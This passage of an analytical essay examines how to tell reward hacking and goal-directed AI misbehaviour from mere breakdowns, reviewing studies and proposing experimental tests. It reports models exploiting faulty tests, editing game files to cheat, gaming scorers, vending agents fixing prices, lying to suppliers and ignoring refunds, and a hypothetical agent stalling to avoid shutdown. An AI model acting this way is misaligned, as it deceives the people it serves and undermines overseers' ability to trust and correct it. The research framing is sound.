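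- In a sales task, the agent could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales.
- In a data-entry task, one of the instruction files was empty, and the agent could pass by making up an answer.
- In two coding tasks, one with easy problems and one with hard ones, one of the tests expected a wrong result.
- An email assistant had to decide whether its user should read a colleague's suggestion to replace it with a better assistant.
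- A customer service agent could withhold the link for rating its work from angry customers.
- In two multiple-choice tasks, a wrong or harmful answer would earn the higher score.

The email and customer service tasks include their own null models. An assistant might tell users to ignore many emails, so the researchers counted only how much more often it hid this one than a similar email about replacing a Slack assistant. For customer service, they subtracted how often the agent left out the link for friendly customers.

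In all four pairs, the second model used exploits more often than the first, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models. On average, exploits rose by 43% in the non-coding settings and 301% in the coding ones. We would expect the larger rise in the coding settings if training had favored exploits, because many of the tasks used in such training involve code. One of the pairs was V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which is closely related to R1-Zero, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

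Part of the increase may come from greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in the harder settings to use an exploit. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also can't tell whether training rewarded similar exploits or taught a general style of reasoning that leads to them. In the first case, the exploits would be adaptations to the reward, and in the second they could be byproducts that happen to score well on these tests.

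A higher rate after training does not by itself show that training selected a behavior for its effect. Loops of repeated sentences also became more common when Qwen3 models were turned into reasoning models. But when Chen and colleagues trained a model to avoid repeated actions, its success rate did not fall, so the loops apparently contributed nothing. An exploit, unlike a loop or a cascade of errors, raises the score, so training can reinforce it.

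Thaman's harder tasks also show why a failure's effect on the score is better evidence of an exploit than the circumstances in which it occurs. Honest solutions to the harder versions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, while the available exploits stayed the same. Exploit rates rose in all 13 models, for example from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Thaman reasonably infers that exploits become more attractive when honest solutions take more work. However, reasoning models also fall into loops more often on harder problems, so a failure that becomes more common with difficulty could be either an exploit or a breakdown.

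The amount of reasoning is slightly more informative. If exploits were careless slips, we would expect more reasoning to reduce them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in six models. All six used exploits more at high effort, though for three the difference was within the margin of error. The pattern was not consistent across tasks, and two Claude models used exploits at least as often without reasoning as with it.

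### Vending agents that went after money

The vending tests that produced the FBI report and Haiku's letters in 2025 have since produced misconduct more closely tied to profit. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 quotes the instructions, under which the agents must maximize their profits relative to their rivals, and after a year "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating". Because this goal is set before the run begins, researchers know in advance what function to test any misconduct for.

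Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five such contests between Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. In one run, Fable 5 first ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later, after it and a rival had undercut each other by pennies, it reasoned that an agreement could pass as "market stabilization" and that at worst the rival would ignore the offer. It also falsely told a supplier that another distributor was cheaper.

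These messages could plausibly make money. Two neighboring machines both earn more per sale if neither undercuts the other, and a supplier that fears losing a customer may lower its price. Fable 5 also compared the possible gain with the worst outcome before it acted, which looks like search during the run if its written reasoning reflects how it decided.

It is less clear that the misconduct worked. Fable 5 finished behind both competitors in the Arena, and when it ran a machine alone, it earned less than the older Claude Opus 4.7. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. A gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally inclined to collude.

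Claude Opus 5 went further in the summer of 2026. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), it invented rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers and broke 11 truces with other agents, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one. It paid out only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty. The agents could report misconduct to management, but they received only an automatic reply that the report "may or may not be acted upon".

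Opus 5 also set a then-record average final balance of $11,182. TechFeed gives this as the average of five runs in which Opus 5 operated alone, so the broken truces cannot explain it, although TechRepublic and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both present it as a result of the competition. In the Arena, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. Sol paid $655 in refunds. If that total also covers six runs, refusing refunds saved Opus 5 only about $108 per run compared with Sol.

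| Model | Reported conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Deceptive and domineering business practices | Best balance running alone, as of June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Price-fixing only, and less of it | Below Opus 4.7 alone; ahead of Fable 5 in the Arena |
| Claude Fable 5 | Proposed every cartel in its Arena runs; lied to a supplier | Below Opus 4.7 alone; last in the Arena |
| Claude Opus 5 | Invented quotes, broke truces, ignored refund requests | Record balance alone, as of July 2026; second in the Arena |

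Among these models, more misconduct doesn't consistently go with higher earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* suggests that Opus 4.8's weak result had a cause other than its better conduct. At its highest setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so the program had to summarize its history more than twice as often, and the model may have forgotten useful facts.

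The contrast with the breakdowns of 2025 is not a controlled comparison either, because both the models and the test changed. Epoch AI notes that the second version added dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds, and the Arena added rivals. These changes created opportunities for misconduct that Haiku and Sonnet never had. The agents in the Arena were also told to maximize profit, so their pursuit of money is weak evidence that they had any goal of their own. They were still far from optimal, since Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year of the solo test.

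### Fitting the reward and aiming at it

A close fit between behavior and reward is good evidence that something optimized the behavior for the reward, but it doesn't show whether the model represents the reward as its aim. Natural selection can produce an eye in an animal that knows nothing about reproduction, and training could similarly produce a habit of looking for stored answers in a model that has no concern for scores. o3 would have written much the same program whether it had such a habit, aimed to pass the checks in front of it, or aimed to get the highest score by any means.

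o3's own words narrow this down a little. A comment in its program calls it a fast solution "for the Kaggle scorer", so the model had evidently taken the scorer into account when it wrote the code. METR also asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR concludes that the model understood what users wanted and was misaligned with it. The answers do show that o3 could recognize the problem when asked. But GPT-4 also recognized most of its own false claims about prime numbers when asked separately, and that did not show that it had been aware of them while making them. The comment is better evidence because o3 wrote it as part of the exploit.

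Anthropic studied a version of Claude Mythos 5, which has the same network as Fable 5, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short written descriptions. In coding tasks where a model could easily manipulate its grader, the descriptions referred to a grader more often as training went on, although the model rarely mentioned one in its text. Most of these references only noted that a grader existed, but a few concerned how the grader would interpret the model's actions.

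The researchers then suppressed the internal activity associated with being graded. The model became less likely to advertise its good conduct, announce that it had followed instructions, or present minor decisions as judgment calls. Its reward for behavior also fell, so the internal representation of a grader had been helping it earn reward, at least through how it presented its work. The suppression had little effect on how it solved the coding problems. Anthropic adds that the final model differs in important ways from the version it studied, and that other features of the training tasks also encourage these habits.

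A model can use information about a grader without making a high grade its final aim, as a student might study the marking scheme to become a doctor. It can also know how to get a higher grade and choose not to. The blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* discusses Anthropic's later findings on Opus 5. That model's internal activity also sometimes indicated that it was trying to maximize its score from a grader. Anthropic examined 18 runs in which Opus 5 might have been underperforming on purpose. In 16 of them, the model had found a way to score more points but declined to use it because that would be "gaming" the test. The runs were not a typical sample, so they don't show how often Opus 5 does this.

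## Tests that separate a broken run from a purposeful one

Claims about purpose depend on what the agent would have done if something had been different, and the log of a single run doesn't show that. An experimenter can find out by running the agent again, either with the same setup or after changing what earns reward, blocking the agent's route, or removing one of its steps.

### Repeating the run

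If thirty agents attempt the date bug and only one blames the clock, the clock theory was probably an accident of sampling. If all thirty blame the clock, something about the model or the task must be producing it. But how consistently the theory appears doesn't establish whether the agents have a goal.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement. They asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. To find out, they used a standard formula from statistics:

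error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its attempts scatter around that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as the variance divided by the error, each summed over a set of questions. A value of 0 means the model goes wrong in the same way every time, and a value of 1 means all the error comes from variance.

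The measure is easiest to follow in software repair, where the outcome is whether the model's code passes each automatic check. Suppose a model passes a certain check in a share q of its attempts. Its error is 1 − q, its squared bias is (1 − q)², and its variance is q(1 − q), so

error-incoherence = q(1 − q) / (1 − q) = q

For a single check, error-incoherence is the pass rate. With several checks, it depends on how the failures are spread across them. A model that always passes one check and always fails another has a pass rate of 50% and an error-incoherence of 0. A model that passes each check half the time has the same pass rate but an error-incoherence of 0.5.

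Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, 500 software repair tasks, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 attempts at each question. In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions.

Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. As Qwen3 models got larger, error-incoherence fell on easy general knowledge questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the researchers call the trend on the hardest questions noisy.

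Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concluded that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will probably fail inconsistently and not in pursuit of a stable goal. The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper's measure, error-incoherence, has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. A model that almost never fails would count as highly incoherent if its few errors were scattered, and that score should reassure nobody if the model's goals were bad. The essay also argues that in most of the paper's experiments, error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew.

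Another critic pointed out that the questions themselves could explain why longer attempts scatter more. For some questions, a long argument may make more of the wrong answers look plausible than a short one can, whichever model is answering. The correlation between length and scatter would still be real, but it would be weak evidence about the models.

One of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Sohl-Dickstein, another member of the team, admitted that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy but defended the measurement. He argued that the measure's relationship with size is complicated but its relationship with length is extremely robust, and that a model secretly pursuing a wrong goal would keep producing the same bad outcome, which would show up as bias. In their revised blog post, Hägele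 and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a well-defined target, which limits what it can measure about hidden goals.

The researcher who suggested the new name also said that the team had not studied whether errors *within* a single run are correlated, which is a separate question from whether they are correlated across runs. In one elaborate vending-agent failure, Claude 3.5 Haiku's letters to its supplier were consistent with one another because the model assumed a theft in all of them, but another run by the same model might not involve a theft.

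A failure can also recur without serving a purpose. Most of the failures in Vending-Bench began with the same mistake, misreading a delivery date, which gained the agents nothing. The software measure can't distinguish this kind of recurring failure from the pursuit of a goal. If a model blames the clock in one attempt, the time zone in the next and a faulty library in the third, but fails the same check each time, its error-incoherence is 0, as though it had consistently pursued one wrong goal.

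A purposeful agent can also look broken, because it can pursue one goal by different means. An agent that wants money might lie to a supplier in one run and fix prices in another, and a good poker player bluffs unpredictably on purpose. Because the actions of such an agent vary, we have to compare the results its goal concerns, such as profits, to see a pattern. Even then, consistent results are evidence of the goal only if they would be unusual for an agent without it.

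### Changing what earns reward

If an agent is pursuing a reward, changing what earns that reward should change its behavior. *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models* (Kroiz, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent had a command line and played chess or 6 × 6 tic-tac-toe against a strong program. In tic-tac-toe, a win earned the agent 10 points, and a draw or a loss lost it 1 point. The agent could buy a hint that gave the best next move, or it could cheat, for example by editing the file that stored the board.

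The researchers varied the point penalty for using a hint and ran each agent 20 times at each penalty. As the penalty rose, all three models used fewer hints and cheated more. At a penalty of 11 points, a win with one hint is worth 10 − 11 = −1, the same as a loss, and these models almost never used one. Three less capable models (o3-mini and two versions of GPT-OSS) often still used hints at that penalty, so their choices gave no sign that they were weighing the points.

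The stronger models' behavior therefore followed the reward, but not completely. Cheating carried no penalty, so a model that cared only about points would never have given up any for a hint. Something else must have held the models back, and the experiment does not identify it. The instructions also told the agents to get the highest score they could, so the result is evidence that they pursued the goal they were given, not one of their own.

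A change in the reward can affect an agent's decisions only if the agent registers the change. o3 and GPT-5 cheated more, and bought more hints, after playing and losing a practice game than after winning one. But merely telling o3 that it had lost made little difference. A tester who announces a new reward in the instructions and sees no change in behavior might therefore wrongly conclude that the reward doesn't influence the agent.

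In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training the change into the model. They worked with versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

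Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it could not finish its coding task without that tool. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

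Training only one copy would not have been enough, because documents about honesty may make a model more honest just by bringing the subject to mind. The earlier version broke its promise much less often after training on either set. Both sets discuss honesty, so comparing the copies removes much of this effect. The comparison suggests that o3's behavior came to depend more on what it thought the grader wanted as its training went on.

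Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. GPT-OSS-120B already favored the grader by an average of 33 percentage points when choosing between two coding styles. The difference was 86 points in a version that other researchers had trained to use exploits.

This test can miss a goal if the model recognizes that it is being tested. In one example, GPT-5.5 noticed that the user's request conflicted with the grader's criteria, concluded that it was being tested, and wrote the code as the user had asked. Although it did not follow the stated grader, it may have been trying to please whoever had set the test.

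The test can also miss a function that comes from training. A model might learn to skip difficult checks because skipping them raised its reward, then keep skipping them out of habit, without considering a grader. Changing its beliefs about the grader would then make no difference. To test for this kind of function, researchers would have to train the model further under the new reward and see whether the habit faded.

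An incentive by itself is poor evidence that an agent acted on it. Elstner describes experiments in four realistic settings where agents could scheme to preserve themselves, acquire resources or protect their goals. Without special prompting, they almost never did. The only exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which schemed in 3% of runs in one setting. Instructions written to provoke scheming could produce high rates, but instructions taken from real products rarely did. These results suggest that explaining a strange failure by what the agent stood to gain will often be wrong, even though such explanations are usually easy to think of.

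### Blocking a route

An agent with a goal should look for another way to reach it when the first stops working. o3 did this when it rewrote a failed exploit to match what the scorer expected. In the games, deducting 11 points for a hint had a similar effect to blocking hints, because a model that took one could no longer get a positive score. The three stronger models turned to cheating.

GPT-5 also cheated in different ways. In one run, it loaded the program that generated the hints and called it directly, which avoided the fee. In another, it played honestly until it was losing, then deleted the game's folder to try to start again. Both actions could improve the score but have little else in common, so a goal explains them better than a fixed habit does.

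But a second attempt is evidence of a goal only if the new route would plausibly work. Haiku's one-second deadline fails this test, as do the new plans that Wang, Wen and colleagues saw agents build on an old false belief.

For a fair test, the experimenter needs to leave a working route open and check how often the agent takes that route when nothing is blocked. Otherwise, a routine action could look like a clever detour. The agent should also have an honest option. When Kroiz and colleagues removed the hints from tic-tac-toe, every model cheated either almost always or almost never. An agent that could only cheat or lose revealed little about its preferences.

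A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. An agent that stops when its route is blocked may have had no goal, or it may have had a goal but failed to find another route.

### Removing a step

One way to remove a step is to delete part of the finished work and score what remains. The other is to return to the moment before the step and let the agent continue from there, which shows how the step affected everything that followed.

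Kroiz and colleagues used the second method. For an outcome m and an action A_i, they measured

E[m | A_0, ..., A_i] − E[m | A_0, ..., A_(i−1)]

The action's measured effect is the average outcome when the agent continues from just after the action, minus the average when it continues from just before. Each average came from 20 runs. It was the number of runs in which the agent bought a hint, divided by the number in which it either bought a hint or cheated.

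The researchers examined four of o3's tic-tac-toe runs in this way, two that ended in cheating and two that ended in buying a hint. In the cheating runs, the action with the largest effect was an attempt to read the opponent's source code. The attempt failed because the researchers had stored the code in an unreadable form, and o3 got only an error message. Even so, o3 was more likely to cheat after the attempt than if it went back to that step and chose an action again.

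The attempt therefore changed the outcome without giving o3 any useful information. Kroiz and colleagues don't know why. The attempt may have acted like a false statement in an agent's context, making o3 more likely to continue with the same approach. Whatever the reason, a step can have a large effect on a run without helping the agent.

In one of the runs that ended in a hint, o3 went straight to its practice game, and the share of hints rose from about 0.5 to 0.8 over the next few actions. Each figure comes from 20 runs or fewer, so a difference of that size could easily be chance. But the finding is more convincing because all four runs branched at the same choice between reading the code and playing the practice game. The researchers call it moderate evidence.

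GPT-5 showed no such pattern. In the run where it called the hint program directly, that call appeared decisive, but GPT-5 never made it again in 20 more attempts from the same point. The true rate of making that call could still be as high as about 14%, so the choice may have been rare or fairly common. Anyone who reads a log backward from a striking outcome will tend to find a moment that looks decisive, since something unusual had to happen somewhere.

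Deleting part of the finished work and rescoring it can also mislead. The score may fall because the part has become necessary, even though nothing selected it for that purpose, as with the third protein in the fungal proton pump. The score may also stay the same when a useful part is deleted, because another part does the same job, as in o3's timing exploit. In that case, the score drops only if the experimenter removes both parts.

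### Agents that have a goal and fail

A serious objection to all four tests is that an incompetent agent with a goal will also fail, possibly in long and elaborate ways. The agent may therefore have had a goal even if the run achieved nothing.

Failures can scatter in different directions even when the target is fixed. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The target was the same every time. Larger networks ended up closer to it, but variance made up a larger share of their remaining error.

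What the objection leaves open is how much a failure tells us. Suppose that an agent without the goal would reach a certain result by accident once in 1,000 runs. The table shows how much a single run should change the odds that the agent has the goal, depending on how good it would be at achieving it:

| Chance that an agent with the goal succeeds | A success multiplies the odds by | A failure multiplies the odds by |
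|---|---|---|
| 99% | 990 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 500 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 50 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.99 |

A success is much stronger evidence for a goal than a failure is against it. Even if an agent pursuing the goal would succeed only 5% of the time, one success multiplies the odds that it has the goal by 50, while one failure reduces those odds by only about 5%. A failure is strong evidence against a goal only if the agent would have been good at achieving it.

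But a failure never raises the odds in this table. The agent may have pursued the goal badly, so the failure doesn't rule the goal out, but that possibility is no reason to believe the agent had the goal. Elaborate detail isn't a reason either if agents without the goal produce just as much of it. If the odds of a hidden goal were 1 in 100 before the run, they are still about 1 in 100 after an elaborate failure by a weak agent.

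Partial progress and average performance are better evidence that an agent pursued a goal and failed. A weak agent may make some progress before it stalls, as the small networks did when they followed the correct path for a while. Over many runs, it may also do slightly better than an agent without the goal, even though it rarely succeeds.

Another test is to restore information the agent has lost, just before it makes the bad decision, and see whether it corrects itself. The essay *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes this for agents whose aims are intact but which have lost track of important information over a long run. It predicts that this, together with prompting agents to ask for information they never sought, would fix most such failures, but it reports no trial.

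This approach can also help identify the goal. Suppose somebody reminds the agent in the clock investigation that the program prints the wrong date, and the agent goes back to the date code. That would suggest it had been trying to fix the date bug all along. In this sense, many elaborate failures are probably failed attempts at the assigned task, so they aren't evidence of a hidden goal.

### The clock run under all four tests

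Suppose that the agent with the date bug had a second instruction. After fixing the bug, it was to run a command that would shut it down and hand the server over to a newer model. It spent all its remaining steps on the clock and never ran the command. Someone suspects that it was stalling to keep itself running. Continued operation is a goal that anybody could have named before the run, so the suspicion is worth testing:

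| Test | If the run broke down | If the agent was stalling |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the run from the start | Some runs blame the clock, while others fix the date and hand over | The detours vary, but few runs reach the handover |
| Make the final command harmless | Long detours are as common as before | Long detours become rarer |
| Show the agent that the clock is accurate | It returns to the date code, or ignores the evidence and keeps sampling | It finds another reason to delay |
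| Go back to step 4 and remove the clock theory | Many runs find the real bug and hand over | Another detour replaces the clock |

In the second test, the agent has to believe that the command is harmless and not a trap. The third test can be inconclusive, because an agent that keeps sampling an accurate clock may be stalling or may be ignoring the evidence. In the fourth, it is important to let the agent continue, because deleting the clock work from the log would shorten the run by about ninety steps whether or not that work had a purpose.

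The size of the predicted effect matters as much as its direction. Suppose that a third of broken runs contain a long detour, whether or not the final command is a shutdown. Suppose also that a stalling agent would take one in 80% of runs when it faces a shutdown. If 10 out of 30 runs with the real command contain a detour, the ratio of the probabilities for stalling and for a breakdown is

(0.80 / 0.333)^10 × (0.20 / 0.667)^20 ≈ 2 × 10^-7

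A breakdown is then the better explanation by a factor of about 4.5 million. But a weaker tendency to stall might raise the rate of detours only from 33% to 40%, and the same 30 runs would then give a ratio of about 0.75, which is hardly any evidence. If the true rate were one third, favoring a breakdown over such slight stalling by 100 to 1 would take nearly 500 runs on average.
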